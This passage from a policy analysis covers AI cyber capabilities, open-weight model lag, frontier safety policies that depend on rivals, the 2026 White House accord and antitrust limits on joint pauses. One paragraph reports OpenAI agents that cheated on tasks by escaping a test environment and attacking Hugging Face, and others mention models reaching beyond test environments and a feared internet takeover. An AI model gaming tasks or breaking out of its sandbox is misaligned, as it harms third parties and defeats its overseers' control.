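How long one company's restriction can matter depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap in October 2026 using Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

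A lag of that length from 7 April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or early November, which is close to what happened. In September, Anthropic already considered GLM-5.3 comparable in kind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5, the June model, in three new simulations. Kimi's weights had come out in November, a lag of about five months.

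Other estimates differ because they cover different dates or different abilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in security work at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

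A single company can gain at most about six or seven months by holding back its newest model, and only if that model is the best and every other closed developer also controls dangerous requests. A company whose model is five months behind the leader would gain a month or two. The restriction would stop mattering as soon as one closed rival sold an equally capable model without safeguards.

In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that attackers would get these abilities anyway. Uren was right about where things were heading, but the lag shows that the prediction was early. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released that month. CAISI found that it was probably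 the most capable open-weight model for security work at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models. NIST also tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 real flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The number repaired is harder to establish. The public records that Epoch AI used are a better guide to repairs, because software makers usually publish a serious flaw once they have a repair for it. The sharp rise in those records in April and May therefore suggests that companies repaired far more serious flaws than usual. Epoch AI expected the figures to keep growing, since flaws take time to reach the records. Palo Alto Networks,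 a Glasswing partner, said that such models had done the equivalent of a year's testing on its products in under three weeks.

A security fix protects people only once they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, point out that a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. They found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap between when a fix is published and when it reaches Firefox users. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. A hospital that cannot switch off its equipment to update it may stay exposed for months.

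Glasswing also helped some defenders much more than others. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Glasswing did include the Linux Foundation and other open-source groups, but a small company without an invitation had to wait for its suppliers to fix their products. Publishing a model's weights makes it available to every defender and every attacker at the same time. Attackers usually need less time to prepare, because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to fix all the important ones and get customers to install the updates.

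### When a delay prevents harm

Suppose a new model can find 10,000 flaws in important software. Defenders with access to the model repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, and attackers get an equivalent model after six months.

| What happens first | Flaws left when attackers get a model |
|---|---|
| Defenders use the model for six months | About 2,600 |
| Defenders use the model for one month, because a rival releases early | 8,000 |
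| Nobody uses the model for six months | 10,000 |

In the first case, attackers never use about 7,400 of the flaws, so the delay permanently prevents harm. In the last, the delay postpones the same attacks by six months. The numbers are invented and leave out new flaws in new software, but the comparison shows why Glasswing's early access for defenders mattered as much as the restriction on everyone else. The two measures also depend on each other, because defenders have a head start only while attackers lack the tool.

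Spam is different because it does harm every month and there is no fixed set of vulnerabilities to repair. A six-month delay prevents six months of extra spam (*hT* in the earlier formula), even if nobody prepares. OpenAI feared this kind of harm from GPT-2, so its delay could have prevented harm without any work by defenders. The delay probably prevented little only because few people wanted to misuse the model.

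Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim from earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. That is weak evidence about April, because by then defenders had been using Mythos for more than four months, and their repairs may have kept September quiet.

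Lambert revisited his claim because of a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws and reported break-ins that people called Black October. He still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it". The wave is difficult to interpret because more disclosures can mean that defenders are finding and repairing flaws before attackers do, which was the purpose of Glasswing, while more break-ins would suggest that the repairs came too late or did not reach enough users.

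Anthropic's likely alternative to restricting Mythos Preview was also milder than an open release. It could have sold the model in April with the safeguards it had at the time, much as OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, whose launch led to no known catastrophe. Compared with such a release, the restriction gave Anthropic nine weeks to improve the safeguards and kept the model away from anyone who could have bypassed the earlier ones. This benefit is smaller than keeping the tool from every attacker for half a year, but it is the fairer measure of what Anthropic's choice achieved by itself.

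### Restraint by open-weight developers

Nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight developer can hold a model back only before release. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one security test, though Epoch AI considers that test too easy to separate the best models. At the repair rate in the example above, two weeks would allow time to fix about a tenth of the flaws.

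Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of cyberattacks. When it released the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training. The company did not want to publish the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any existing one, as Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

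Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the release still gave attackers a much stronger free tool than Moonshot had offered before. The cuts probably removed so little because Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding ability, and a model that understands code well can also find mistakes in it. Someone with the weights could also train the model further to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

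Moonshot gave up little commercially. By its own figures, the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and coding is what most of its customers pay for. The effect on attackers was even smaller, because DeepSeek's model scored higher on the hacking test and was also free to download. Moonshot's standard rules out only weights that would push capabilities beyond those of models already released, so it becomes looser as other developers release stronger models.

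Decisions about releasing models may not remain purely a matter of company policy. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws.

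## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic decided to hold back GPT-2 and Mythos Preview after building them. Frontier developers have also written policies that set out in advance when they would hold a model back. A frontier safety policy has four main parts:

1. a capability threshold, meaning something a model would have to be able to do to become much more dangerous, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon;
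2. a test of whether a model has reached the threshold;
3. a safeguard that the company must have ready by then, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security against theft of the model; and
4. a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguard is missing.

Keeping the promise to stop work could set a company back more than any other part of its safety policy, because rivals can continue. Several companies have therefore made their policies depend on what rivals do.

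### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures.

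Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. In the 2023 version, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In a note in the October 2024 version, it added that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

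The policy did lead Anthropic to build better safeguards. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, which includes filters that check both requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) described the cost as reasonable when it explained the 2026 revision. Earlier in May 2025 it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that theft by a few insiders mattered little to the risks ASL-3 addressed. There is no known case of the promise making Anthropic stop training a model.

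Testing was harder than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It added the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but could not use such uncertain results to persuade other companies or governments to act.

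Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It feared that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

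This is the replacement argument, and Anthropic changed its behaviour because of it before any replacement had happened. The company acknowledged this but thought the situation it feared was likely enough to prepare for.

Besides competition, Anthropic cited the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such security existed could have meant pausing for many years.

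### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Three commitments in the new policy depend on what competitors do. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
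| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, where competitive pressure is strongest and the old promise would have hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

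In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases outside the table. This wording leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

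The threshold is a doubling of the pace at which AI improves. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July because it kept finding cases where the wording worked badly.

The judgement was close. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot properly check the November decision because, as Zinner points out, too little of the forecasting evidence is public.

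Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic had planned the following measures for this point:

- ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or by other AI systems;
- systematic checks of how its models behave and what they tend to do;
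- an internal team better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try; and
- public reports on all of these, with at least one independent reviewer.

Anthropic was already working on some of these measures. In October, it completed a version of the fourth measure for filters against chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

The industry-wide recommendation at the same threshold is far stricter. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither teams backed by the most powerful states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Before 2026, safeguards were required at a similar threshold, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without them. Under the new policy, the company is expected to work on the problem and report its progress.

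Yet on 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a safe lead, so the delay seems to have been voluntary rather than required under the table above. A company can delay a model without having promised to, but others cannot plan on it doing so.

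### Rival clauses at other companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability, that could create new risks of severe harm. The April 2025 update added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

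Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI. The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, particularly the public announcement. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. Once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a second adds little risk and a third adds less, so each company can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, as could each of Glover's bandits, who took one bean from every plate.

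The situation in OpenAI's clause is no longer hypothetical. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, arguably fits the description.

Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. Under Meta's framework from the same month, the company would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. This condition would not be met if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

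By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the policies of three of its main competitors already depended partly on what other companies did. Anthropic's October 2024 note came before all three. Whether or not the competitors copied it, exceptions that apply when rivals are careless spread among the leading companies within about six months, faster than the safety policies themselves had spread.

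### Evidence for a race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also spread safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks the process works best for a leading company.

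The account is plausible, since Google's staff had real influence over Project Maven in 2018. But Amodei gives no figures, and he runs the company whose strategy the theory justifies. If the theory is right, safety policies should have spread after 2023, and companies should have copied one another's best practices and kept their promises.

Other companies adopted similar policies. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both. But governments were also encouraging companies to publish such policies. Britain had asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework appeared a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one by February 2025, and four more signed later. Anthropic's example may explain why OpenAI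 acted so early, but for most of the others, an invitation from two governments is at least as good an explanation.

By late 2025 the safety frameworks of 12 companies had much the same structure, and some companies had followed Anthropic in filtering questions about biological weapons. But they did not copy one another's best practices thoroughly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the leader could have gained 17 percentage points just by copying its rivals. Nearly all the companies failed to specify a capability threshold for pausing development, the commitment that competition would make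 hardest to keep.

Those scores measure what companies wrote. Other researchers have checked whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, which seven companies signed in July 2023 and nine more signed later. The eight commitments include outside testing before release, research on societal risks and protection of unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

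A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well without describing how. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check does little to reassure rivals. The large gap between OpenAI and the average is also evidence against the idea that peer pressure had raised all companies to a common standard.

Companies also kept the Seoul commitments unevenly. xAI had only a draft framework by the deadline, promised a final one within three months and published it in August 2025, about three months late. That month, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March without first publishing detailed safety results. Neither company faced a penalty.

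Newer research adds little firm evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories, and rates the commitments as having the weakest institutional design. One person made all the ratings. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and finds that competition can weaken ethics oversight even where a company keeps the formal structures in place. This matches the prediction of a race to the bottom, but the study relies on public documents and includes no company under less competitive pressure for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of competition from other causes.

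Company frameworks have had their clearest success in shaping legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all draw on them, and GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Lawmakers mainly adopted the duty to write and publish a framework, and California still lets each company choose its own thresholds. As with DNA synthesis, governments had a voluntary practice to copy, but the AI companies had not agreed on one standard for the law to adopt.

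### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of benefiting from a reputation it did not deserve. The statement said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company had quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests.

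The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Tegmark, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had ties to Anthropic's competitors. In its announcement, the Center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

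That last charge has good support. After reading the share filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's business plan centered on automating AI research, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development by itself.

Anthropic did also weaken its pledges, but it is only partly fair to say it did so "quietly". In February it published a long explanation of what it was giving up and why. But in November it disclosed in a share filing that it had met its most important threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages.

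In his essay of the same month, Amodei defends Anthropic against the charge of racing. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that the company has made many mistakes in handling this. But he argues that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. The delay announced on 30 November supports his argument, though the revision in February is evidence against it.

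In a way, the statement is an example of the pressure Amodei's theory relies on, since a company with a reputation for safety was criticized for lowering its standards. But the signatories singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as safer than its rivals, even though they believe those rivals are also racing to build self-improving AI. A company that has promised less can avoid this kind of criticism. If other companies notice this, the pressure will discourage them from making ambitious promises as well as from breaking them.

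### Whether a conditional promise is weaker

An absolute promise protects the public more than one that depends on rivals, if the company keeps it. Anthropic kept its old promise for nearly two and a half years, while the required safeguards were feasible, and gave it up once it expected that the next ones would not be. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The ropes were useful because Ulysses could not undo them, whereas Anthropic could always change its policy. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and changes need only the approval of its board, after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission.

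Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. Making an absolute promise and then withdrawing it damages trust, so a modest promise that a company keeps may do more for trust between rivals.

A conditional promise can also give a rival a reason to wait, which an absolute promise cannot. In the first payoff table above, if the rival knows Anthropic will wait whatever happens, its best choice is to release early. If Anthropic will wait only as long as the rival does, releasing early earns the rival 8 instead of 10, and waiting becomes the better choice. This works only if the rival believes the promise and each company can see what the other is doing.

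Anthropic's actual conditions are harder to satisfy. Its promise to match its rivals' safeguards applies only if every competitor near the threshold has contained the risk. If five such competitors each have an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 59%. At 80% each, it falls to 33%. One competitor's failure to contain the risk releases Anthropic from this promise, and would release other companies that adopted the same wording. OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness, because one high-risk release by a rival developer is enough to trigger it.

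A safety promise that depends on what rivals do is more credible than an absolute one, but it offers less protection against the least careful developer, where protection matters most. Pledges by the careful companies cannot fix that. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer and judge whether each developer's safety arguments were good enough.

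## The White House accord of 2026 and earlier industry self-policing

Anthropic asked its rivals to hold back along with it in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Tens of thousands of people had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training, but no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

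Over the summer OpenAI lost control of a swarm of AI agents. To cheat on their assigned tasks, they broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

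### Four rivals endorse a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
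3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. He expected tests before release to be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

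Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz reports. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Altman agreed that afternoon. That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

The companies gave up little by agreeing in public, and Berkowitz suggests that doing so may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. The companies would give up more by slowing down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about what the other will do. Both were preparing to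 sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay.

Late the same night, Sacks dared the companies to slow down voluntarily and wrote that otherwise their call might be "an election-season psyop". The dare has one merit as a test, because anyone can check the result.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law and said that Anthropic had taken initial steps towards following them voluntarily. He hoped to "formalize" those steps over time, so for now the company can change them at will.

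Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. He also postponed OpenAI's share offering because the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while privately owned. The delay is costly for a company that needs large amounts of capital, but it does not slow the development of any model. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not promise any specific step.

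The clearest case of a slower release is the six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, 11 weeks after the essay. None of the other three companies is known to have delayed a model for the same reason. Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge by deciding on its own to delay a release, but the joint slowdown has not visibly begun.

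### What six companies signed

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, the heads of the leading companies met President Trump and signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

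1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls; and
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

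The first layer also covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which a model reached beyond its test environment. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open whether governments should eventually turn its measures into law.

The 2026 White House accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

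The accord's auditors could have much less access than the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, although he writes that the accord advocated similar steps. An auditor who assesses a company's controls may visit once a year and see only what the company has agreed to show, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators on site during training. The accord also omits his second step, a limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

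Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both develop AI models and rent out the computers on which other companies' models run. No Chinese company signed either, including Z.ai and Moonshot, whose open-weight models largely determine how soon attackers get new hacking tools. Even if all six signatories complied fully, attackers would therefore get those tools about as soon as they would have otherwise.

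### Deadlines for December and January

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
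| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

Outsiders can check some of these promises, which is an improvement on the original text. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the internal standards are due, so the auditors may start work without knowing what to measure. The board committees may have no audit results to discuss when they meet in January.

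The task force may matter more than the deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his deputies include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A company that misses a deadline will have to explain itself to officials with power over its contracts and mergers. This puts government pressure on companies even without a binding rule, though nobody has said how the officials would use their power.

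### Arguments over the accord

Supporters see the accord as a workable first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg said it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Speed is a good argument in its favour, since the companies agreed on it in less than three weeks while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals of the House's own AI task force obsolete (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

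The board committees could also matter. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. A company could also ignore such concerns from an internal team like the one in the second layer. They are harder to ignore when a board committee hears directly from that team, because directors who do nothing about a written warning may have to explain why in court.

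Tom Wheeler objected to this approach before the signing, arguing in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that laboratories need a reason to make decisions in the public interest. He later criticised the accord for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it, though it does not reject self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks legal liability and regulation are the only way to reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Some liability already exists. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, brought under a California law against computer intrusion.

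The most specific weakness concerns the auditors' independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or agree on a narrow scope that leaves the largest risks out of a favourable report. Two companies could both fulfil the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the two-page accord. Karpf's worry about evaluators paid by the industry also applies, since each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

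### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

The companies have a legal reason for signing an accord about controls rather than speed. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to develop and sell less, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

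A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials approve the agreement.

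An agreement's risk depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models until all of them meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compared several versions of this scheme, having considered milder forms of cooperation in an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

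| Step | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| A company pauses by its own decision | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies test each other's models, share reports of incidents or write technical standards | Probably lawful if they keep to safety, but uncertain, especially for unreleased models |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's product |
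| Companies sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Companies pause because a law requires it | Largely none |

Companies have already used the second option. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released, possibly because the companies feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

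Whatever makes a pause hold also helps to prove an illegal agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies pace themselves because each can see what the other is doing and will race if the other cheats. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and consequences for cheating would create those conditions, and a plaintiff could present all of them as evidence of a conspiracy.

Even a public offer carries some antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, and the company settled in 2006. An AI company's offer to slow down if others do is similar in form, though its purpose is very different.

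Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Endorsing the same essay does not necessarily mean that the four executives agreed on anything, and there is little sign that their companies slowed down together. But defending such a case is expensive even for a company that wins.

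### Why critics call an exemption a ruse

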